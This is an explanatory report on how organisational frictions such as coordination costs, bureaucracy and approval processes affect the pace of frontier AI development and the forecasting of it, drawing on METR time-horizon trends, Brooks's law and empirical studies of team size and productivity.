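# How organisational frictions affect the pace of AI development and of AI forecasts

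## What organisational frictions are and how AI progress is forecast

Organisational friction is any loss of research or engineering output caused by how a company organises its people rather than by limits on compute (the computing power of AI chips), data, money or ideas. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day), and the work takes hundreds or thousands of people. Forecasters who estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore have to decide whether and where to include these losses in their calculations.

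The losses take four main forms. Coordination costs are the time and errors that arise when a company divides work among people or AI agents, keeps them informed and combines the results. Bureaucracy is the delay that approvals, layers of management and internal politics add to decisions. For example, a researcher who knows which experiment to run next may still need a manager's permission to use the chips. Competition for researchers reduces a company's output when rivals hire away its staff, because replacements need time to learn what their predecessors knew. Technical debt consists of past shortcuts in code, data or infrastructure that make later changes slower. Each form can worsen the others. If the engineer who wrote a data pipeline leaves for a rival and nobody else understands it, the pipeline becomes technical debt, and the team that inherits it has to spend meetings working out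 what it does.

Other things besides organisational frictions slow AI development and can look similar from outside. Some are physical limits, which are shortages of chips, electricity and buildings. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a company waits almost no time for chips it rents, about half a year for tens of thousands of chips it buys, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Customers can also be slow to adopt AI. A bank that takes two years to start using a model delays the effects of AI on banking, but it affects the development of the next model only through the developer's revenue. A company may also choose to slow down for safety.

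The line between organisational frictions and physical limits is not sharp. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. Presumably a good part of that difference came from how the company ran the project.

### How a company builds a frontier model

To build a model, teams first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and ask lawyers which sources they may use. The company then pretrains the model in a single very large run on many thousands of chips, during which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Because the run is expensive, the company fixes the design before it starts, and a team whose improvement isn't ready by then waits for the next model.

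Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant or agent. Staff show the model good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Separate groups usually handle coding, mathematics, safety and conversational style, and a change that improves one group's scores can lower another's, so somebody has to merge the contributions and settle disputes. Meanwhile, researchers test ideas in small experiments before anyone commits a large run to them. These experiments compete for the same chips, and researchers wait partly because chips are limited and partly because of who decides how to allocate them.

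Testers inside and outside the company then evaluate the model, measuring what it can do and how it misbehaves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. These take around a day in theory, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people check whether the model cheated.

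Integration and release come last. Engineers fit the model into the systems that serve customers, product teams adapt their applications, and executives sign off. Some of the time in the sequence is serial time, taken by steps that must follow one another. For example, a three-month pretraining run lasts three months however many people the company hires. The rest of the time depends on whether the right person is free, informed and allowed to act when the previous step ends.

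### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters extrapolate trends, model the inputs to research, or rely on expert judgement, and they often combine these three methods. To extrapolate, they need a measure that rises smoothly over time. The one they cite most is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

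METR measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, then the chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The curve doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

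The horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a human, not by how long an AI can work unattended. The human in this comparison is a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. METR's tasks have clear instructions, are scored automatically and can be done without consulting colleagues. Organisational friction is therefore almost absent from the tasks, but it affects the graph's other axis, the date on which a company managed to release the model.

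In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Because the task sets differ, comparing these figures gives only a rough check, but it implies a doubling about every four months, which is close to the reported rate.

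That pace is faster than the earlier trend. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days for models since 2023. Horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year on the long trend, about sevenfold on the trend since 2023, and about tenfold at the November rate.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the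 harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the growth rate.

Doubling the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AIs than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A bend in the graph can thus come from the measuring scale rather than from a change inside a company. The easy stretch does not explain the recent speed-up, though, because the best models had already passed it by March 2025.

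Naam (2026) raises a harsher objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. So even if benchmark ability stays on trend, forecasting how much it adds to research inside a company also requires estimating how well it carries over to real work.

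### Modelling inputs and asking experts

A forecaster can model the causes of a trend instead of extending the trend line. The central quantity is usually effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains its next model with five times the compute, using new algorithms that need half as much compute as the old ones to reach a given result. Effective compute then rises tenfold. The factor of five comes from chips and money, and the factor of two comes from research effort, the combined input of researchers and experiment compute. Organisational friction slows progress mostly through its effect on research effort.

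The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) combines both approaches. It extends METR's trend to the horizon that full automation of coding would require, then corrects for forces that a straight line leaves out. The trend would bend downwards if growth in compute, investment, energy or recruiting slowed, and upwards if AI sped up AI research. The results depend heavily on how the modellers handle these forces. An earlier version gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for an AI that codes better than people do, while the December 2025 version gave 2032. Most of the shift came from changes in how the model treats automated research rather than from new data about AI.

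Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, lays out the same sort of reasoning as a loop. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. Each link can be strong or weak. If experiments need scarce chips, for instance, extra labour adds little to total effort. Organisational friction weakens the same link, because labour that spends its day waiting or in meetings does not become research effort. (Growth equations express such losses by raising research effort to a power below one.)

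Expert judgement ranges from surveys to one informed person's probabilities. Surveys are unreliable on this subject. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Individual forecasters tend to start from a trend and then adjust it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes doing this in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours, in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

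By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median, although the harder task set makes the comparison inexact.

### Constant and changing frictions

All three methods rely on past data from companies that had meetings, approvals, departures and old code. Whether a forecaster should make a further deduction for friction depends on whether the friction is changing. Suppose a company's research output would double every year without friction, but friction consumes 40 per cent of it for three years.

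| Research output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without friction | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Friction stays at 40% | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Friction rises to 55% in year 4 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Friction falls to 25% in year 4 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 600 |

A forecaster who sees only the outputs of 60, 120 and 240 will predict 480 for the fourth year. If friction stays at 40 per cent, that prediction is right, even if the forecaster doesn't know about the friction. Subtracting 40 per cent for bureaucracy would count the same loss twice and give 288. Constant friction lowers output but doesn't change its growth rate. If friction rises to 55 per cent in the fourth year, output grows by only half, to 360. If it falls to 25 per cent, output reaches 600, two and a half times the third year's figure. In both cases the growth rate changes, so extrapolating from the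 first three years gives the wrong forecast.

Epoch AI argues that the delay between deciding to build a cluster of chips and getting it grows with scale, by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. A constant delay of two years would shift the whole curve of compute two years later without making it less steep, whereas a growing delay also flattens it. On Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, whose stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, extrapolating the trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and the growing delays push that to around 2035.

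A worsening friction calls for an adjustment to the forecast only if it starts to worsen faster or more slowly than it did over the years in the data. If the share of output that survives friction has shrunk by a tenth every year, the company's output runs 60, 108, 194, 350, growing 1.8-fold each year. This trend is shallower than a doubling but just as regular, so a forecaster can safely extend it for as long as friction keeps worsening at the same rate.

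### Growing companies and faster progress

AI companies have grown quickly. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, from 150 to 275. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report that the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI's staff thus grew twelvefold in about three years, slightly more than doubling each year. Not all of these employees do research, and the planned hires included product and sales staff.

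Measured progress has sped up, although growth on this scale should have held it back if large organisations waste more effort than small ones. The evidence includes the shorter doubling times and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI separately found an acceleration on three metrics, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics,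 where computers can easily check the answers and where companies have focused their training.

Several explanations fit these facts. Friction may have grown while compute and help from AI grew faster. Davidson adds that part of the speed-up took no extra effort because progress became easier, as with the gains from reinforcement learning. Friction may also have worsened at a steady rate as headcount grew, in which case the existing trend already includes it. Or the research teams may have stayed small and quick while the company hired other staff around them. We cannot tell which explanation is right from faster progress alone, because it shows only that the gains exceeded the losses. In the table above, for example, output still rises by half in the year that friction jumps from 40 to 55 per cent.

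## Coordination costs: why doubling a team does not double its output

Researchers have measured coordination costs more thoroughly than most other organisational frictions, because software teams leave detailed records of who changed which code and when. Much of this work responds to an argument Fred Brooks made in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframes. The project took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and more than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak.

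### Brooks's law

Managers often measure a job in person-months, the number of people multiplied by the number of months they work. This is a sound measure of cost, since three people working for four months cost as much as twelve working for one, but a poor measure of progress. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as when they reap wheat.

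Some tasks cannot be divided among workers. Brooks compares them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Debugging is often like this, because programmers have to fix one error before they can see the next. Other tasks can be divided, but every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work. The time spent on training rises in proportion to the number of newcomers, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to teach them.

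Time spent communicating can rise faster than that. If each of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 links, because each person has n−1 colleagues and each link joins two people. Ten people have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950. Suppose, for illustration, that each link takes 1 per cent of both people's working time. Ten people then produce as much as 9.1 people who don't need to coordinate, twenty produce as much as 16.2, and fifty as much as 25.5. Beyond about fifty, each new hire takes more time from colleagues than they add. A hundred people would each have 1 per cent of their time left for other work, and together they would produce as much as one person working alone.

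Brooks applies the argument to a project that is running late. Three people have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months, and they take two months to finish the first month's work. If the rest of the estimate was right, 9 person-months of work remain and two months are left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete 2 person-months of work. At least 7 person-months of work then remain for five people, with one month left. They also have to divide the work again, which wastes some of what they have done, and test for longer. Brooks concludes that the product will be as late as if the manager had hired nobody. His general rule, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", is known as Brooks's law, though he admits it is an outrageous oversimplification.

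The example doesn't quite prove the rule. The original three would have finished after five months. Five people need another 1.4 months to do 7 person-months of work, so they would finish after 4.4 months if there were no further work. Redividing the tasks and extra testing would have to add 3 person-months to cancel the time saved. But the hiring certainly raises the total effort, from 15 person-months to at least 18.

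Tarek Abdel-Hamid reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (1989). He modelled hiring, training, communication and errors on a real software project, and varied how late in the project managers kept hiring. Late hiring always made the project more expensive but did not always delay it. The risk of delay was greatest near the end, when newcomers had too little time left to make up for the time spent training them.

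How fast a company grows therefore matters as well as its size. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, then at any time half of its employees have been there for less than a year.

### Hierarchy, modules and Conway's law

Companies avoid most of the 4,950 links by organising people into groups. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 links inside the teams and 45 among the leaders, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. In a strict tree, where people talk only to their manager and their own staff, there are 99.

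The drawback of a hierarchy is that two engineers in different teams have to communicate through their leaders, who are busy and may garble the message. Brooks calls this tree structure a "barely passable approximation" to the network of conversations that the work needs. Companies restore some of the missing links with committees, task forces and staff who report to two managers.

A company could also keep the team small. Brooks imagined ten people building OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed that easier communication would make them seven times more productive again. They would still have needed about ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete. A company in a race may therefore be right to accept much lower output per person to finish sooner.

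Modular design reduces the need to communicate. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should know how to use one another's modules but not how the modules work inside. The OS/360 team did the opposite and gave every programmer all the documentation. Within six months it was five feet thick, and about 150 pages changed every day. Brooks at first thought it disastrous to depend on perfectly defined interfaces, but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he conceded that Parnas had been right. Even with modules, somebody has to define the interfaces early, programmers who misunderstand what lies behind an interface introduce bugs, and an improvement that requires changes to several modules needs the agreement of several teams.

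In *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, Capiluppi and Adams looked for the benefit of modules in ten years of records from KDE, a large free-software project. They linked developers who had changed the same files, giving more weight to pairs who shared more files. These links were about half as dense when KDE had between 50 and 230 developers as when it had around ten. Capiluppi and Adams attribute the drop partly to splitting the project into teams. Above 250 developers the density rose again, perhaps because some people worked across several teams. The size of that rise is unclear, because the paper's results give a density up to six times that of the ten-person project, while its conclusion gives about the same density. The records leave out email and chat, where much of the coordination presumably took place.

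Dividing the work also affects what people build. Melvin Conway, a programmer, argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations produce designs that copy their communication structures, a claim now known as Conway's law. Two modules can work together only if their designers agree on an interface, so the connections between modules tend to match the communication between their designers. In Conway's example, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. An organisation is unlikely to find the best design if that design needs close cooperation between groups that rarely talk.

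If the way people are organised shapes the software they write, it should help to predict where that software fails. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested this on Microsoft's Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*. For each of more than 3,000 program files, they calculated eight organisational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had left the company, and how far up the hierarchy one had to go to find a manager responsible for most of the edits. About 86 per cent of the files their model classed as failure-prone were in fact failure-prone, and it identified about 84 per cent of all the failure-prone files. A model based on how much the code had changed scored about 79 and 80 per cent on these measures, and models based on other features of the code did worse overall.

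This finding supports Conway's law only indirectly. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili did not check whether the design of Vista mirrored Microsoft's organisation. Difficult components may also both fail more often and have more engineers working on them. Finally, the researchers measured failures rather than speed, although repairing failures takes engineers' time away from building the next version.

### Measuring output against team size

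The Ringelmann effect is the fall in individual output as a group grows. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope and reported in 1913 that each pulled less hard in a larger group. He blamed mainly poor coordination, but people may also try less hard when nobody can tell who did what. Studies of software teams usually measure the two losses together.

The effect of coordination costs is hard to isolate in early industry figures. Brooks reports that at Bell Telephone Laboratories, groups of 60 and 83 programmers wrote about 600 words of program per person-year, while groups of 9 and 13 wrote about 2,200. But the large groups wrote control programs, which are harder to write than the small groups' translators. Productivity also falls with program length when one person works alone. In another study Brooks cites, single programmers wrote a program half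 as long in less than a quarter of the time.

Later researchers have summarised the relationship between team size and output with an exponent, α. If output per person is proportional to s^α, where s is team size, then total output is proportional to s^(1+α), so doubling the team multiplies output by 2^(1+α). Doubling the team doubles output if α = 0 and adds nothing if α = −1.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, estimated such exponents for 58 popular open-source projects, using more than 580,000 commits (saved sets of changes) by more than 30,000 developers. They measured weekly output by the number of characters that developers added, deleted or replaced, and counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member. Output per member had an exponent of −0.86, so doubling the team raised total output by only about 10 per cent.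 When they counted commits instead of characters, the exponent was −0.75 and the gain about 19 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the loss a company would suffer. A volunteer who corrects one line in March still counts as a team member in December, whereas a company's employees work all year. When Scholtes and colleagues divided output only among the people who had made a commit that week, the exponents were −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for characters. Each doubling of the team was therefore associated with a fall of 15 per cent in commits per active developer and 22 per cent in characters. Team size explained 16 per cent of the variation in commits and 8 per cent in characters, and they warn against using these fits to predict a particular team's output.

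Projects also differed widely. In Specs, a shared catalogue of software packages in which contributors mostly add their own files, the exponent for characters per member was about −0.12. In ZF2, a framework for building websites, it was about −1.9, so total output fell as the team grew. Developers in ZF2 also had to revise the code of more colleagues as the project expanded.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues built a more balanced sample in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). They started from a database of more than 125 million repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and removed personal projects, copies and repositories that did not contain software. They then drew projects from ten bands of team size, from 2–4 people up to 872–1,711. The 201 projects they selected had more than 100,000 developers and over 3 million commits. They divided each project's history into 42-week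 periods and compared the number of people who contributed code in each period with eight measures of output, such as commits, lines changed and the complexity of the code.

Output per person fell on all eight measures as teams grew, with exponents from −0.20 to −0.34. By these estimates, a team that doubles in size produces 58 to 74 per cent more. Gote and colleagues then controlled for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the edits were to other people's code. With these controls, the exponents ranged from −0.36 to −0.52, so output per person fell by 22 to 30 per cent with each doubling.

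The first set of exponents is the better guide to what happens when a team grows. Developers in larger teams tend to edit the code of more colleagues, and developers who do this are more productive, which offsets part of the loss. Holding the number of colleagues constant leaves out this benefit. Neither set shows what would happen if a manager doubled a given team, because the comparison is among teams whose sizes were not set at random.

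Editing other people's code seems to be one source of the loss. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), studied who revised whose code and found that developers are less productive when they edit a colleague's code than when they edit their own. This fits Brooks's account better than laziness alone, since people who divide work have to spend effort understanding each other's parts.

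### Why some researchers find the opposite

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi reported in 2014 that open-source teams become more productive per person as they grow. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette defend that result against Scholtes and colleagues. In 164 projects, commits per five-day period rose on average as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about two and a half times as many commits. When more than 30 to 50 developers were active at once, the effect faded and output rose roughly in proportion to their number.

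| Source | Output per person | Exponent α | Total output if the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholtes and colleagues | Characters changed in a week, per member | −0.86 | × 1.10 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Commits in a week, per member | −0.75 | × 1.19 |
| Gote and colleagues | Eight measures over 42 weeks, per contributor | −0.20 to −0.34 | × 1.58 to 1.74 |
| Gote and colleagues | The same, with collaboration held constant | −0.36 to −0.52 | × 1.39 to 1.56 |
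| Maillart and Sornette | Commits in five days, per active developer | about +0.33 | × 2.5 |

Maillart and Sornette offer two explanations for the gain. One person's commit may prompt others to respond, setting off a burst of activity. Or, since a few developers write most of the code, a larger group may be more likely to include one of them, in which case nobody becomes more productive by joining. A third possibility is that an approaching release brings out more developers and makes each of them busier. Group size and output per developer would then rise together in a five-day count even if neither caused the other.

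The two sides also disagree about whether commits are a fair measure of productivity. Scholtes and colleagues argue that the number of commits must rise at least in proportion to the number of active developers, because each makes at least one. Maillart and Sornette give a counterexample in which 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 make 86, so the average per developer falls even though everyone contributes. Their arithmetic is right, but Scholtes and colleagues also object that developers in large teams split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts, which would make large teams look more productive than they are.

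Gote and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose developers who edit the code of two colleagues produce 10 units in teams of five and 9 in teams of ten, while those who edit the code of five colleagues produce 15 in teams of ten and 13 in teams of twenty. Output falls with team size in both groups. But if the teams of five in a sample mostly belong to the first group and the teams of ten to the second, a researcher who ignores the difference will compare 10 with 15 and conclude that larger teams do better. Small projects far outnumber large ones on GitHub, so a random sample makes this mistake more likely. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers.

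The choice of projects is only part of the explanation. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each side's method to the other side's projects. Using the 2014 study's method, they found rising output per person in 55 of the 58 projects that Scholtes and colleagues had chosen. Using the method of Scholtes and colleagues, they found falling output per person in 130 of the 159 projects they could trace from the 2014 study.

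Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. The 2014 calculation kept only statistically significant slopes, which discarded many periods when extra people made little difference. Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first months, when a few founders often upload a lot of existing code, so small teams looked very productive. With both biases reduced, output per person rose with team size in about 85 per cent of projects by one method and 37 per cent by the other. Much of the dispute about small teams therefore remains open. The positions are closer on large teams, since even Maillart and Sornette find no extra gain beyond about 50 people working at once, and frontier AI companies are far larger than that.

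### Evidence from companies

Company data avoid the problem of occasional volunteers but are usually harder to inspect. QSM, a firm that sells tools for estimating software projects, compared large-team projects in its database with the industry average. On small projects, large teams delivered somewhat earlier than average, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times for one of a million lines, and their software had more defects. QSM gives no sample size. Its data compare teams of different sizes, so they don't test Brooks's claim about adding people to a late project. Managers may also have given the hardest projects to the largest teams.

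Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, used a large database of projects to model how effort depends on the size of the software and of the team. They concluded that doubling a team does not halve the time it needs, and that the best team size depends partly on how much the finished software is worth. Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, studied whether larger products take more effort per unit of functionality, and found that the answer varied with factors such as the programming language. An exponent for product size measures something different from an exponent for team size, so forecasters should not substitute one for the other.

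Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, found that software changes involving more than one of a company's sites took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at a single site, mainly, it seemed, because they involved more people. A later study of Windows Vista by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) found almost no difference in failures between components built at one site and those built at several, especially after allowing for the number of developers. Together, the studies suggest that an AI company can do good work across several offices, but should expect the work to take longer when splitting it brings in more people.

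### From open-source code to AI research

AI companies write a lot of software, so the mechanisms that Brooks described should operate there too. The exponents are harder to apply to AI research because they are based on changes to code, while the output that matters is a better model or algorithm. A researcher who spends a month showing that a promising idea fails may change very little code but save the company a large training run.

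Experiments also need chips. If a company doubles its researchers without buying more chips, each has half as much compute, and output per person would fall even if coordination were perfect. That loss comes from a physical limit rather than an organisational one, and the open-source data contain almost nothing like it. Scarce compute also changes which coordination failures do the most harm. An engineer losing a day to meetings does little harm if the chips stay busy with useful experiments. Wasting compute does much more, as when two teams unknowingly run the same large experiment, or a team tests a design because nobody told it that the design had already failed elsewhere in the company.

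The losses probably also differ between stages of the work. Researchers can test many separate ideas in parallel, somewhat as contributors to Specs add their own files. Combining the successful ideas in one training run is more like working on ZF2, because each change can interfere with the others. A company could therefore double the number of ideas it tests and still get far less than twice the improvement in its next model.

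For these reasons, the range of −0.20 to −0.34 is a reasonable starting point for the software side of AI development, but it does not measure AI research as a whole. It also cannot replace the parallelisation exponent in growth models, which covers duplicated discoveries and other losses besides coordination. The range comes from human teams rather than teams of AI agents.

Even a rough exponent helps a forecaster judge whether a trend already reflects coordination costs. Suppose a company doubles its staff every year and the range from Gote and colleagues applies. Output per person falls by 13 to 21 per cent a year, but total output still grows by a steady 58 to 74 per cent, which a forecaster can extrapolate. If hiring slows to 50 per cent a year, output growth drops to between 31 and 38 per cent, even though coordination costs are rising more slowly than before. The forecaster then needs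 to adjust for the slower hiring, but not for the company's size.

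## Bureaucracy: approvals, layers and internal politics

Unlike coordination overhead, bureaucracy delays work that people are ready to do, through a company's rules or the way it distributes authority. Suppose two engineers who sit side by side agree on a change to the code that loads training data and finish it in an afternoon. Company rules require a committee to approve such changes, and the committee next meets in three weeks. Coordination took almost no time because the engineers only had to talk to each other, so the three-week delay comes from bureaucracy.

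The delay in this example is harder to classify if the committee also warns other teams whose work the change could break. Without the committee, the engineers would have had to find and tell those teams themselves, which might have taken two days. Those two days count as coordination, and only the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. Researchers can rarely split a delay this way using company records, so studies of approvals and hierarchy usually measure a mixture of the two.

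### How waiting times add up

How much an approval process delays research depends on whether each piece of work needs the result of the one before. Suppose a researcher plans 20 experiments, each taking a day to run and a day to analyse, and a manager takes two days to approve each one. If the experiments are independent, the researcher can request all 20 approvals at once and loses two days in total. If each experiment depends on the one before, the researcher waits 20 times, and the work takes 80 days instead of 40. If a committee approves experiments only at a weekly meeting, the same sequence takes 140 days, or one week per experiment.

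Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects, describes Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2. It ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, and the team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models. At least 80 per cent of its experiments used a small model, and these normally finished in under a day. In 130 days, about as long as Tülu 3 took, a team that needs a day to run an experiment and a day to study the result can complete 65 rounds, each building on the last. A two-day approval before each round would cut that to 32. The team could still run as many experiments by pursuing several ideas at once, but it would have half as many chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

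Waits also grow faster than the number of requests. If requests arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time from request to decision is 1/(c − r) weeks, where c is the number of requests a reviewer can handle in a week and r is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle 10 and receives 8 takes half a week on average. With 9 requests the average is one week, and with 9.5 it is two, so a 19 per cent rise in requests quadruples the wait. Approval delays can therefore worsen abruptly in a company that grows steadily, unless it adds reviewers or drops some approvals.

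### Approval boards in software companies

Much of the evidence on approvals comes from DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. DORA surveys technology workers about how long a finished software change takes to reach users, how often their organisation releases changes, how long it takes to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes cause failures.

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on this research, reported that organisations did worse on the first three measures if an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, had to approve changes, though their changes failed about as often as anyone else's. The book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on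 the book, organisations performed better if colleagues reviewed one another's changes or if there was no approval process, and worse if outsiders had to approve every change. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance.

DORA's 2019 research found that teams needing external approval delivered more slowly, and it found no evidence that they had fewer failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers an explanation: when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage when something in them is wrong. Teams also performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, so a company can recover some of the lost time by making its process clearer, without abolishing it.

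Approval boards rarely reject changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at the firms it reviewed had approved more than 90 per cent of major changes, and that some had rejected none in 2019. Engineers may still test a change more carefully when they know that somebody will ask about the tests, so High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), which quotes these figures, goes too far in concluding that a board with a 100 per cent approval rate is not a control.

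The survey results are correlations. A bank with fragile old software may have both an approval board and slow releases because of that software. The failure rates are also ambiguous. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, so boards may be most common where changes are riskiest. An ordinary failure rate there could mean that the boards help. The finding about delay is easier to accept, since a change that has to wait for a meeting takes longer.

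### Team size and new ideas

Many people who argue that large organisations lose their inventiveness cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and uses an index meant to separate work that replaces earlier ideas from work that extends them. For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R). If F is 40, B is 10 and R is 50, the paper scores 0.3.

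The index fell as teams grew, even when Wu and colleagues compared the same person's work in teams of different sizes, so inventive people's preference for small teams does not fully explain the pattern. Evans concluded in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should support many small and largely disconnected efforts.

Later researchers have disputed the finding because large teams cite more references. A longer reference list makes it more likely that later papers cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score regardless of what it contributed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli allowed for this in 2024 and found that the index rose slightly with team size. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but attributed it to counting only five years of citations. They argued that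 small teams' papers take longer to win recognition, and found that small teams' advantage returned when they counted citations over ten years or more.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, weakened this defence. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the index. The index now rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years, over thirty years or with no time limit. They also devised a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, its mean was 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked an award-winning or otherwise celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the award, compared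 with 26 to 79 per cent for the old index.

But the new index has its own bias. A paper cited far more often than the works it references scores close to 1 almost automatically, because the papers that cite both it and one of those works cannot outnumber the papers that cite that work. Celebrated papers and large teams both attract many citations, so both results may partly reflect fame. Huang and Xie also leave out patents and software, and they do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

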